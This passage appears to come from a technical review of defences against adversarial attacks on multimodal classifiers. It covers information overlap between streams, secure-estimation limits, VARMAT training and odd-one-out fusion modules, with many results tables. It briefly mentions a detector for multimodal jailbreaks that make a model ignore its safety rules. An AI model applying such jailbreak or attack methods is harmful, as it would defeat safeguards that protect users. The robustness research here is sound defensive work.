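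$$\min_{g_1+g_2=\beta_3} \max\{\,b_1 + \lVert g_1\rVert_1,\ \ b_2 + \lVert g_2\rVert_1\,\}.$$

Neither total can be smaller than that source's private weight. The two totals also add up to at least $b_1 + b_2 + b_3$, because splitting the shared weights cannot reduce their combined size, so the larger total is at least half of that sum. Some split always reaches the highest of these limits, which makes the smallest possible worst case

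$$\max\left\{b_1,\ b_2,\ \tfrac{1}{2}(b_1+b_2+b_3)\right\}.$$

Two examples with a single shared feature illustrate this. The last three columns give the fall in the margin in units of $\epsilon$.

| Private weights | Shared weight | Split of the shared weight | Source 1 attacked | Source 2 attacked | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 and 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
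| 1 and 6 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 and 6 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

When both private weights are 1, splitting the shared information evenly between the sources reduces the worst case from 5 to 3 without reducing clean accuracy. If the private weights are 1 and 6 instead, no split can bring the worst case below 6, because source 2 still has its private weight of 6 even when source 1 supplies all the shared information.

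So if the model must still classify every clean input correctly, reweighting can protect shared information but not private information. To get below 6, the model would have to rely less on the private part of source 2, and it would then misclassify some clean inputs. Shrinking all the weights together would not help, since the margin would shrink by the same factor. But if few inputs lie near the boundary between the labels, a model that is allowed some errors may be able to put less weight on the private part and lose little accuracy.

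The best split also depends on the attacker's budget for each source, and Kim and Ghosh set these budgets equal. Suppose the attacker in the first example can change source 2 by twice as much as source 1. The best split then takes three units of the shared weight from source 1 and one from source 2, and an attack on either source lowers the margin by 4.

### Does training against joint attacks find the best split?

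Kim and Ghosh conclude that if neither source's private part dominates, ordinary adversarial training against joint attacks on both sources is enough to protect against an attack on one. The algebra supports only a weaker claim, that joint training allows the balanced split but doesn't favor it. A joint attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the two totals. In the first example, this sum is 6 for the even split (3 + 3), the one-sided split (5 + 1) and every split in between. Joint training rules out only splits whose weights partly cancel, such as 5 and −1, for which the sum of the totals is 8.

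Training against attacks on only one fixed source would be worse. The model could minimise the damage from an attack on source 1 by taking all the shared information from source 2, which would raise the damage from an attack on source 2 to 5. This may help explain why, as *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) mentions, adversarial training on one channel can weaken a model against attacks on another. To favour the balanced split, the training objective has to include the larger of the two single-source losses.

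Random noise behaves differently because its expected squared error depends on the squared weights. Splitting a shared weight of 4 evenly gives $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, while a one-sided split gives 16. Training with noise on both sources therefore favours the even split, but that split is not always best when only one source is noisy. With private weights of 1 and 3 and a shared weight of 4, the even split has a worst-case error of 13 times the noise variance, and a split of 3 and 1 reduces it to 10 times.

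Kim and Ghosh tested noise training on their camera-and-laser car detector. For the easiest cars, training with noise on both sensors raised its worst single-sensor score from 47.4 to 61.5. Training on whichever single-sensor noise caused the larger loss raised it to 71.7 and left the clean score almost unchanged at 76.3, but for moderately difficult cars the clean score fell from 72.7 to 67.1. With a fusion layer that mixes selected feature channels instead of averaging them, joint noise gave the higher worst single-sensor score for easy cars, 74.2 compared with 68.2 for single-sensor noise.

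These experiments did not include adversarial attacks, and the benefit carried over poorly to them. Yang and colleagues adapted the same fusion layer and training strategy to adversarial perturbations. Their car detector had an average precision of 71.4 on clean data but only 4 to 9 when they attacked one of its three streams.

### How much real streams overlap

Karren Yang and colleagues trained models without one of the streams, which gives a rough idea of how much the others could repair. In the kitchen data, the model had to identify a verb and an object from three streams, which were image frames, optical flow and audio. The car detector used a colour image, laser depth and a depth map estimated from stereo cameras.

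| Task | All three streams | First stream left out | Second left out | Third left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen verbs (frames, motion, audio) | 59.0% | 55.8% | 50.0% | 53.9% |
| Kitchen objects (frames, motion, audio) | 42.1% | 31.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Cars, average precision (colour, laser depth, stereo depth) | 93.5 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews (audio, video, text) | 79.8% | 78.6% | 73.4% | 69.8% |

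Leaving out the frames lowered the score by 3.2 percentage points on verbs and 10.7 on objects. Motion and sound can evidently replace much of what the frames reveal about the action, but less of what they reveal about the object. In the car data, any two streams did nearly as well as all three, so the information needed to repair an attack on one stream was available in the other two. But the detector with concatenated features did not use it, and its score fell to between 1.6 and 14.3 when one stream was attacked.

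Overlap between two streams can also give less protection than it appears to if both depend on the same sensor. The stereo depth map is computed from camera images, so someone who tampers with the cameras could alter both the colour stream and the depth map.

Information theory describes the overlap more generally. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, divide the information that two modalities provide about the label $Y$ into four parts:

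$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

$R$ is shared (redundant) information, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the private (unique) parts, and $S$ is synergy, which appears only when the modalities are combined. If the four kitchen actions are equally common, the label contains two bits of information. The verb accounts for one shared bit and the object for one bit private to the images.

Synergy is missing from that example, but it matters for tasks such as deciding whether a caption matches a picture. Neither the caption nor the picture alone may provide any information about the answer. An attacker who falsifies either one then removes all the evidence, even though the other is clean. If modality 1 becomes useless and the classifier knows to ignore it, the loss is

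$$I(X_1;Y\mid X_2) = U_1 + S,$$

an identity that *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) includes among its basic equations. Clean streams can therefore replace neither private information nor synergy.

The size of each part depends on the definition because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the basic requirements give only three equations for four unknowns. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the competing measures and shows that some desirable properties are incompatible. But the loss $U_1 + S$ is the same under every definition that satisfies the identity, because it equals an ordinary information measure. The most that the clean stream can repair is therefore better defined than the amount of information the two streams share.

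### Why two streams cannot settle a disagreement

Even fully shared information may not be enough, because the classifier also needs to know which stream to believe. Suppose the images indicate "cut" and the sound indicates "wash". Three premises imply that no classifier can always get this right:

1. The attacker may have altered either stream, but not both.
2. The attack is strong enough to make a stream look like a normal example of another label.
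3. The classifier has no information apart from the two streams.

By the first two premises, the person may be washing while the attacker has altered the images, or cutting while the attacker has altered the sound. The classifier receives the same input in both cases, so by the third premise it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Changing the fusion method or the training cannot help, because the argument applies to any function of the two inputs. If the two cases are equally likely, no rule does better than chance.

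Engineers have worked out the general version for sensors in systems such as power grids. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves that a receiver can recover the true state of a linear system only if fewer than half of the system's sensors are under attack. The receiver can therefore correct for at most one attacked sensor out of three, and none out of two.

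To correct an attack on one sensor, a classifier needs any two possible states to produce different readings on at least three sensors, so having three sensors is not always enough. In the kitchen example, "wash" and "cut" must differ in the images, the sound and the transcript. If they do, and only the images indicate "cut", an attack on one stream can explain the input only if the true label is "wash". But if the people in the clip are talking about the weather, the transcript fits both labels. Only one clean stream then distinguishes "wash" from "cut", and when the images and the sound disagree, the classifier cannot determine which was attacked.

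Detecting an attack requires less overlap than correcting it. Chong and Kuijper (2016), in *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks*, proved separate conditions for the two, and give an example with two sensors in which an attack on one is detectable. For an attacker who controls one stream, their conditions amount to the following:

| Streams that distinguish the two labels | Can the receiver detect the attack? | Can it correct the attack? |
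|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |

The first row describes an attack on private information. If an attacker makes a cup look like a plate, the images and the sound both still indicate "wash", so comparing them does not reveal the attack.

These theorems assume noise-free measurements. In a real classifier, a clean stream can be unclear or wrong, so even three streams don't guarantee a correct label. The limit extends beyond linear systems. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) also requires more than twice as many sensors as the attacker controls.

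A system can work with fewer clean sensors if a less specific answer is acceptable. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) allows attacks on all sensors but one and computes a set of states guaranteed to contain the true one. A two-stream classifier could similarly return "wash or cut". This is useful if a person can check the clip, but not if a machine has to act on one label immediately.

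Even when three streams share information, the fusion step has to compare them to find the attacked one. Karren Yang and colleagues trained a module to do this, and it was more reliable on tasks where the streams shared more information.

### Knowledge that can break the tie

A classifier with two streams can do better if one of the three premises is false. For instance, the designer may know that the microphone is on a protected cable and the camera is on an open network, in which case the classifier should rely on the sound whenever the two disagree. Past attack rates are a less reliable basis for this choice. If nine out of ten earlier attacks altered the images, relying on the sound would have been right in about 90% of the resulting disagreements, but an attacker who learns the rule can alter the sound instead.

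The second premise may also fail because the attacker's budget is too small. Suppose the images favour "cut" by a margin of 6 and no permitted perturbation can move this margin by more than 4. The images must have favoured "cut" by at least 2 before any attack, so an attack cannot be the reason they favour it. Fawzi and colleagues mention limits on the attacker and prior knowledge of the system's state as ways to narrow the possibilities, but do not pursue either.

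An attack may also leave traces other than disagreement. FlowGuard, a detector described in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026), compares a model's predictions from text alone, from the image alone and from both. Combining normal inputs usually makes the prediction more certain, but attacks across modalities can make it less certain or move it away from both single-modality predictions. The examples are jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, so they provide little evidence about small perturbations. Clean inputs that disagree could also make the prediction less certain, and an adaptive attacker could try to avoid leaving these traces.

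Constraints that don't come from the input streams can also help. If the kitchen has no knife, "cut" is impossible whatever the images suggest. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the more general constraint that one object cannot have two labels. It combines two vehicle detectors for drone footage, one trained on colour images and the other on infrared.

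Abduction means looking for the explanation that best fits the observations. In this method, an explanation specifies which detector to trust for which class. The method chooses the explanation that labels the most objects while keeping contradictions below a set limit. Under the one-label constraint, "car" and "bus" cannot both be right, but the constraint doesn't identify which is wrong. To help decide, the method uses a learned error detector, which compares each detection's features with typical features from the training data. If a conflict remains, the method keeps the label with the higher confidence.

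Leiva and colleagues simulated an attack by choosing one of the two detectors for an object and replacing its label with a random wrong one. The table gives F1 scores without an attack and with a 90% chance of an attack on each object:

| Method | Clean | 90% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.680 | 0.367 |
| Voting without a tie-break | 0.672 | 0.16 |
| Voting, higher confidence breaks ties | 0.672 | 0.376 |
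| Abductive fusion, exact solver | 0.672 | 0.395 |
| Abductive fusion, faster approximate solver | 0.672 | 0.410 |

Most of the improvement over simple voting came from the confidence tie-break, which raised F1 from 0.16 to 0.376. Abductive fusion added another 0.02 to 0.03. On clean data, the two detectors hardly ever disagreed, so abductive fusion had almost no conflicts to resolve.

The experiment also differs considerably from an attack on one of two input streams. Each test scene was either a colour image or an infrared image, and both detectors processed it, so a perturbation of that image would have reached both. The simulated attack replaced only the predicted label. A detection labelled "bus" could therefore still have the features of a car, and the error detector checks for this kind of mismatch. A real perturbation could change the features and the confidence too, and the tie-break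 would then favour the attacker whenever the false label had the higher confidence.

In a larger test, Leiva and colleagues used six detectors trained for different weather conditions and made three of them output the same wrong label. With half of the detectors wrong in the same way, no method can guarantee a correction from the labels alone. At a 90% attack rate, abductive fusion with the exact solver still had an average F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.35 for voting with the confidence tie-break. The tie-break made practically no difference to abductive fusion, so the learned error detectors probably provided most of the advantage. But this attack, too, replaced labels instead of perturbing images, so it did not test whether an attacker could also fool the error detectors.

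## Adversarial training that treats modalities differently

Clean streams can correct an attacked stream only where they carry the same information. To protect information that only the attacked stream carries, that stream must become less sensitive to perturbations, which is the purpose of adversarial training. With several modalities, whoever trains the model must decide how strong the training attacks should be and which modalities they should target.

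### Which modality to attack during training

Write $L_i$ for the loss under an attack on modality $i$ alone. The main options are:

- attack one fixed modality, which minimises a single $L_i$;
- attack each modality in turn, which minimises the average of the $L_i$;
- attack each modality separately and train on the attack that causes the largest loss, $\max_i L_i$;
- attack all modalities at once;
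- concentrate on the modality that a preliminary test shows to be the most vulnerable.

Training on $\max_i L_i$ comes closest to an attacker who picks the most damaging modality, but every update needs a separate attack on each modality. Attacking the modalities in turn takes less computation. Kim and Ghosh compared the two methods on their car detector, using random noise. For the easiest cars, both had a worst single-sensor score of 71.7. For moderately difficult cars, training on the maximum scored 62.1 and taking turns scored 57.6, while joint training, with noise on both sensors at once, scored 52.7. When they deleted three quarters of one sensor's scan lines instead of adding noise, training on the maximum scored 73.3 for the easiest cars, compared with 65.7 for joint training and 64.8 for taking turns.

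Attacking one modality at a time also leaves the others clean, which gives the encoders a reliable training target that they would lack if every modality were attacked. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a method for CLIP that pulls the features of an attacked image towards those of its clean caption, and the features of an attacked caption towards those of the clean image.

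In a joint attack, the attacker has to coordinate the modalities. *Band Together* (2026) reports that in recommender systems, an attack that promotes an item to many users can get conflicting gradients from the item's picture and its text, because different users respond to each.

*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a joint attack on audio-visual classifiers that raises the loss and makes the audio and video features less similar. To save computation, the attack reuses one perturbation for all the frames in a segment. On Kinetics-Sounds, training on these attacks gave 2.28 percentage points more robustness than the next-best method, CRMT combined with adversarial training. But the test used the same joint attack as the training, which favours the paper's method.

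### How training one channel can weaken another

*Safety in Embodied AI* warns about training on one channel, based on camera-and-laser experiments by Wang and colleagues. They trained their YOLOv4 detectors on single-step attacks that could change camera pixels by two brightness levels or move laser points by 0.3 metres. They then tested the detectors with PGD on each sensor.

Training on camera attacks made the detectors much worse under laser attacks. Part of this was a general loss of accuracy. Even without an attack, the early-fusion detector's score on the Waymo data fell from 0.361 to 0.200. But Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern on a second dataset, KITTI, where its score without an attack fell only from 0.478 to 0.411. Training on laser attacks usually weakened the detectors against camera attacks as well, though by less.

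Part of the reason may be that shared weight shifts to the other source, as in Kim and Ghosh's linear model. That shift doesn't explain why training on camera attacks also made the early-fusion detector less robust to most camera attacks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training attack. After training on attacks that covered the whole image, a late-fusion detector drew a greatly oversized box around a car, which gave a poor idea of where the car was.

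Wang and colleagues found that joint training, which the survey presents as the countermeasure, helped only slightly. It made the early-fusion detector more robust to attacks on the whole image or all the laser points. But the late-fusion detector was still less robust to camera attacks than it had been before any adversarial training, and every jointly trained YOLOv4 detector was less robust to laser attacks confined to the cars.

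The choice of attack area mattered more than they expected. Joint training on attacks confined to the cars almost always gave better robustness than joint training on unrestricted attacks, even when the test attack was unrestricted. It also cost less clean accuracy, as these KITTI scores show:

| Detector | No adversarial training | Camera attacks | Laser attacks | Joint attacks | Joint attacks, cars only |
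|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, early fusion | 0.478 | 0.411 | 0.398 | 0.424 | 0.446 |
| YOLOv4, late fusion | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| AVOD (cars only) | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.653 | 0.672 | 0.713 |

Joint training worked better on AVOD, the detector Kim and Ghosh had used. Training on attacks against one sensor made AVOD slightly more robust to those attacks but less robust to attacks on the other sensor. Compared with training on laser attacks alone, joint training gave about the same robustness to laser attacks and far more to camera attacks. The test sets had only 202 images from Waymo and 118 from KITTI, so small differences between detectors mean little.

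### A score for each modality's vulnerability

Joint training normally gives every modality the same relative budget, even though one is often much easier to attack than the others. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, 2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar and found that moderate camera perturbations were enough to do severe damage.

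VARMAT, short for Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training, measures these differences during training. It comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose feature-space budgets provided a common scale for comparing modalities. Let $x_m$ now stand for the encoded features of modality $m$, and let $\|\cdot\|$ be the square root of the sum of squared entries. The attacker may change these features by at most

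$$\epsilon_m = \lambda\, w_m \|x_m\|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the overall strength and the shares $w_m$ add up to one. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_m \langle \nabla_{x_m} L,\ \delta_m \rangle.$$

Each term is largest when $\delta_m$ points along the gradient and uses its whole budget. The inner product then equals the length of the gradient times $\epsilon_m$, so

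$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m\, v_m, \qquad v_m = \|\nabla_{x_m} L\| \cdot \|x_m\|.$$

The vulnerability score $v_m$ is thus the gradient norm times the feature norm. The gradient norm measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the features. The score includes the feature norm only because the budget is proportional to it. With a fixed budget, the score would be the gradient norm alone. One forward and one backward pass give both norms for every modality.

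### Moving the budget to the weakest modality

An attacker can use the scores to divide the budget unequally. VARMAT's attack first turns them into fractions of their total, $\bar v_m = v_m/\sum_k v_k$, and then applies a softmax with temperature $T$:

$$w_m = \frac{e^{\bar v_m/T}}{\sum_k e^{\bar v_k/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, and a temperature close to zero gives almost everything to the modality with the highest score. Here is an invented example with $T = 0.5$, the value in the experiments:

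| Modality | Gradient norm | Feature norm | Score | Equal share | Share after reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| Text | 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 26% |
| Audio | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 33% | 20% |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.27 for equal shares and 0.34 after reallocation. It would be 0.5 if the attacker put the whole budget into video, which is always the best choice under the first-order estimate. But the estimate becomes unreliable for large changes, so spreading the budget may work better in practice. At $T = 0.5$, the formula gives any one of three modalities at most 79% of the budget.

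The reallocated attack was stronger against every adversarially trained model in the experiments. On CMU-MOSEI, one model's accuracy was 61.73% under ordinary PGD and 53.63% under the reallocated attack with the same total budget.

### From the attack to a training penalty

Zhang and colleagues decided against the obvious defence, training on the reallocated attack, because they wanted to build on fast adversarial training, which saves computation by using single-step attacks. Single-step training can fail through catastrophic overfitting, where a model resists the training attack but not stronger ones. Several fast methods guard against this by starting each perturbation from the one used in an earlier epoch (a pass through the training data), but a budget that keeps changing interferes with this reuse.

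VARMAT therefore attacks all modalities with equal shares and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{x}+\delta), y\big) + \beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L(f_\theta(\mathbf{x}), y)\|.$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the clean features. A modality with a larger gradient contributes more to the sum, so reducing its gradient by a given percentage lowers the penalty more.

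The penalty leaves out the feature norm, so the modality it penalises most may not be the one with the highest score. In the example, it would act most strongly on text, although video is the most vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues accepted this because a model trained to reduce the full score could easily do so by shrinking its features. The attack budget is a fraction of the features' size, so the permitted attack would shrink too. At $\lambda = 0.5$, if one modality gets the whole budget, features of size 10 allow a change of 5, while features of size 0.1 allow a change of only 0.05. An attacker who alters the raw input doesn't have to respect this limit. The features may also become too small to carry much information.

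They tested this version too. The table shows accuracy on CMU-MOSEI under PGD, first with attacks on the features at $\lambda = 0.5$ and then with attacks on the inputs at $\lambda = 0.1$. The rows are four fast training methods. FGSM-RS starts from random perturbations, and the other three reuse earlier ones:

| Base method | Full score penalised, features attacked | Full score penalised, inputs attacked | VARMAT, features attacked | VARMAT, inputs attacked |
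|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 75.83% | 7.15% | 68.49% | 9.58% |
| FGSM-EP | 74.52% | 29.51% | 68.58% | 50.03% |
| FGSM-MEP | 74.31% | 13.74% | 67.46% | 39.33% |
| FGSM-PCO | 72.80% | 2.76% | 65.58% | 53.67% |

Penalising the full score was the better defence against attacks on features with all four methods, and its accuracy under those attacks was close to its clean accuracy. Most of that robustness disappeared when the attack changed the inputs, so testing only with feature attacks would have overstated how well the defence works.

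A low gradient penalty isn't evidence of robustness, because a model can lower the penalty just by rescaling. If it makes its features ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, its predictions and the effect of a relative attack stay the same, but the gradient norm and the penalty fall to a tenth. This rescaling can't explain the gains under feature attacks, since it would leave those results unchanged.

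### What VARMAT achieved

The experiments used HighMMT, a transformer designed to handle many kinds of input, and three datasets. CMU-MOSEI contains opinion videos and UR-FUNNY tests the recognition of humour, both with video, audio and text. AVMNIST combines images and sounds of digits. Training used attacks with $\lambda = 0.01$, and the main tests used $\lambda = 0.2$ and 0.5. A prediction counted as robust only if it was correct both before and after the attack. Under PGD with $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy was as follows:

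| Base method | CMU-MOSEI, base / VARMAT | UR-FUNNY, base / VARMAT | AVMNIST, base / VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76% / 68.49% | 40.45% / 56.43% | 1.78% / 3.08% |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77% / 68.58% | 49.43% / 57.18% | 0.35% / 11.08% |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79% / 67.46% | 46.50% / 54.25% | 1.22% / 4.50% |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73% / 65.58% | 41.21% / 59.55% | 1.17% / 5.70% |

VARMAT raised accuracy under attack in all twelve comparisons. Clean accuracy on CMU-MOSEI hardly changed: it rose from 78.83% to 79.15% with FGSM-RS, and the largest loss with any method was about one point. A model without adversarial training had 77.92% clean accuracy but classified nothing correctly under this attack. When single modalities were attacked, VARMAT helped most where the model had been most vulnerable, without weakening the other modalities. This is a better result than Wang and colleagues got with single-channel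 training.

The gains reported in Zhang and colleagues' abstract (12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 percentage points) are the largest differences for each dataset, and each comes from a different attack. The 12.73-point gain on CMU-MOSEI is over FGSM-RS, the weakest baseline. The best VARMAT model's gain over the best baseline is only 4.79 points on that dataset. On UR-FUNNY under PGD, it is about 10 points.

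The AVMNIST results are poor. The model that did best under PGD reached 11.08% accuracy, and always guessing the same digit would get about 10%. That model's clean accuracy had also fallen from 67.72% to 62.16%.

An ablation on CMU-MOSEI compared several ways of using the vulnerability information, again under PGD on the features with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
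|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack all modalities equally | 55.76% | 63.77% | 63.79% | 61.73% |
| Attack only video, the most vulnerable | 51.88% | 59.96% | 62.76% | 64.98% |
| Attack all, reallocating the budget | 35.54% | 17.51% | 52.14% | 26.60% |
| Attack all equally, penalise only the most vulnerable | 62.63% | 66.79% | 65.15% | 63.45% |
| Attack all equally, penalise all (VARMAT) | 68.49% | 68.58% | 67.46% | 65.58% |

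For three of the four methods, concentrating the training attack on the weakest modality was worse than attacking all modalities equally. Reallocating the budget was much worse for all four. The clash with reused perturbations can't fully explain this, because FGSM-RS doesn't reuse perturbations from earlier epochs and still lost 20 points. Penalising only the most vulnerable modality gave part of VARMAT's gain, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from smoothing the model's response in general, and less from singling out one modality.

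### How far the results can be trusted

The vulnerability score is measured on features, so it leaves out the encoders, and the input-space results suggest that this matters a great deal. Under input attacks, VARMAT's accuracy ranged from 9.58% to 53.67% depending on the base method, while its accuracies under feature attacks were all within three points of each other. VARMAT with FGSM-PCO as the base method had the lowest accuracy under feature attacks and the highest under input attacks. Zhang and colleagues don't report input-space results for the same base methods without the penalty, so it's unknown whether VARMAT improves robustness to input attacks.

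The PGD attack was fairly weak as well. It took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget long, so the perturbation fell short of its full size if the gradient changed direction along the way. Longer steps would avoid this.

Results from training with a gradient penalty need particular care, because a model can lower the penalty just by becoming more confident, which weakens gradient attacks without making the model more robust. PGD did more damage than single-step FGSM in every published comparison, which is evidence against the crudest form of this problem but doesn't rule out subtler ones. The models also withstood attacks 50 times stronger than those used in training, which is unusual enough to need checking.

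A convincing test would attack the raw inputs, with a realistic budget for each modality, and include the base methods without the penalty. It would use more and longer steps, several random starts and an attack on the margin, along with perturbations transferred from other models in case VARMAT's gradients are misleading. It should also give the whole budget to each modality in turn and repeat the training, since the published tables don't show how much the results vary between runs. A baseline that always predicts the most common label would help too, because its predictions never change under attack even though it is useless as a classifier.

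Later studies have used parts of this programme on other models. In *FusionAudit*, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 and compared three random seeds. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on both text and images, with a separate budget for each. The attack targets the complete defended classifier, alternating between changing a suffix added to the text and taking PGD steps on the image. No published study appears to have applied tests like these to VARMAT, so its gains have been shown only against fairly weak attacks on features.

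## Modules that detect and exclude the attacked modality

Adversarial training reduces how much an attack changes the encoders' features. Another option is to leave the encoders unchanged and train the fusion step to ignore whichever stream the attacker has altered. Karren Yang and colleagues built a defence of this kind after finding that ordinary fusion gave almost no protection, even when only one of three streams was attacked.

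### One attacked stream against two clean ones

Their three tasks used kitchen actions, street scenes and film reviews. The kitchen clips come from EPIC-Kitchens, a set of 39,596 first-person videos, and an answer is correct only if it names both the right verb (out of 126) and the right object (out of 331). The street scenes come from KITTI, where the model must find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The attacks on the kitchen clips and street scenes used ten steps of PGD, with perturbations of up to 8/256 for video frames and optical flow, 0.8 for audio, and 16/256 for each of the three KITTI streams.

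Without an attack, the model with concatenated features got 30.2% of kitchen actions right, and an attack on any one stream reduced this to zero. Average precision for cars fell from 93.5 to 14.3 when the colour image was attacked, to 1.6 when laser depth was attacked, and to 3.6 when stereo depth was attacked. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 79.8% to as low as 39.5%. Averaging the streams' outputs did no better, and average precision for cars was between 3.1 and 12.6 under attack.

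When the frames were attacked, the clean streams still had some influence on the averaged scores. The averaging model almost never ranked the correct verb first, but it ranked the correct verb in its top five for 58.1% of clips, compared with 85.9% without an attack. The concatenation model did so for only 25.0% of clips under attack. An attack only has to raise one wrong verb above the correct one, so it can succeed even when the clean streams keep the correct verb near the top.

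Attacks transferred from a single-stream classifier worked almost as well, leaving accuracy on kitchen actions between 0.1% and 0.5% for both kinds of fusion. Keeping the fusion step secret therefore does not protect a model from an attacker who can obtain one of its encoders.

### How the odd-one-out module works

The defence is based on odd-one-out learning, in which a network receives several items and has to pick the one that doesn't fit. With $k$ streams, it works as follows:

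1. Each encoder turns its stream into features $z_i$. The encoders come from ordinary training, and their parameters stay fixed.
2. An odd-one-out network $o$ takes in all the features and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. The first $k$ are the probabilities that stream 1, stream 2 and so on is the altered one, and the last is the probability that all streams are clean.
3. A set of $k+1$ small fusion networks, or branches, combines the features. Branch $e_i$ leaves out stream $i$, and branch $e_{k+1}$ uses every stream.
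4. The module adds up the branches' outputs, weighted by the probabilities:

$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(\mathbf{z})_i\, e_i(\mathbf{z}).$$

The remaining layers compute the label from this sum.

Suppose an attacker alters the images given to the kitchen classifier, and the correct label is "wash". The branch without images scores "wash" above "cut" by a margin of 6, while the branch with all three streams scores "cut" above "wash" by 14. For simplicity, the example assumes that the remaining layers are linear, so the margins mix in the same proportions as the features. If the odd-one-out network gives a 90% probability to altered images and 10% to no attack, the final margin for "wash" is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 14 = 4. If it gives 50% to each, the margin is −4 and the classifier outputs "cut". The classifier outputs "wash" only when the network gives altered images a probability above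 70%.

The module therefore reduces the weight of false evidence but doesn't remove it completely. Nothing limits how strongly the all-stream branch can favour "cut", and offsetting a stronger false signal would require an even more confident detector. The detector also has to identify the right stream as attacked. Only one of the four branches leaves out the images, so the false evidence gets through if the detector identifies the audio instead or detects no attack.

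### Training the detector and the branches together

For every training example, the procedure uses one clean version and $k$ attacked versions, each with a different stream altered. Let $q_0$ be the probability that the odd-one-out network gives to "no attack" on the clean version, and $q_i$ the probability that it gives to stream $i$ on the version where stream $i$ is the altered one. The detector's loss, averaged over the training examples, is

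$$-\log q_0 - \log q_1 - \dots - \log q_k.$$

The first term rewards the network for recognising clean inputs, and the others reward it for identifying the altered stream. These terms need no manual labels, because the attacked stream is known during training. A second loss measures errors in the final prediction on the same $k+1$ versions. Each update adjusts the odd-one-out network and the fusion step to reduce the sum of the two losses.

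The training attacks target the complete current model, including the odd-one-out network, so they change as the defence improves. This is adversarial training that updates only the fusion part. Keeping the encoders fixed saves less computation than one might expect, because with three streams and ten-step PGD, each update takes 30 attack steps, and every step on images or sound has to pass a gradient back through an encoder.

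In the car detector, the three streams are pictures of the same scene, so their features line up by position. The odd-one-out network runs separately at each position, so the module can exclude the colour image in one part of the scene and use it in another.

### Results against a model that knows which stream to drop

The natural baseline is a model trained without the attacked stream, because a perfect detector would always choose that model. The table also includes a gated fusion model. Karren Yang and colleagues trained it on single-stream attacks as well, but not to identify the altered stream. All attacks were white-box attacks on the defended model. The car scores are average precision at medium difficulty, and the others are accuracies.

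| Task | Attacked stream | Gating | Odd-one-out module | Model without that stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Frames | 6.2% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Kitchen actions | Motion | 14.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Kitchen actions | Audio | 7.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars | Colour image | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars | Laser depth | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews | Audio | 69.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
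| Film reviews | Video | 64.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| Film reviews | Text | 59.4% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

The module beat gating in all nine cases, by the largest margin on cars. If a single-stream model's accuracy on kitchen actions also falls to about zero under these attacks, the recovered share is 77% for frames, 93% for motion and 86% for audio. Karren Yang and colleagues describe the module as within 20% of the model without the attacked stream, which is true in percentage points but not in relative terms, since 16.8% is 23% lower than 21.9%.

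Most of the remaining loss on the kitchen clips comes from the limited information in the other streams. With the module, object recognition accuracy was 24.2% when the frames were attacked, compared with 42.5% on clean clips. The model trained without frames reached only 31.4%, so no detector could have recovered much more than a third of that drop by excluding the frames.

Testing only with transferred attacks would have hidden most of the difference between the defences. The module was less than two points ahead of gating under transferred attacks on the frames, compared with more than ten under the white-box attack. Attacks that altered the encoded features directly gave a similar ranking, with the module scoring 20.8% to 23.5% on kitchen actions and gating 6.7% to 14.2%.

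### How much of the gain comes from detection

The odd-one-out network chooses among four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are its actual rates, with the attacked streams in the same order as above:

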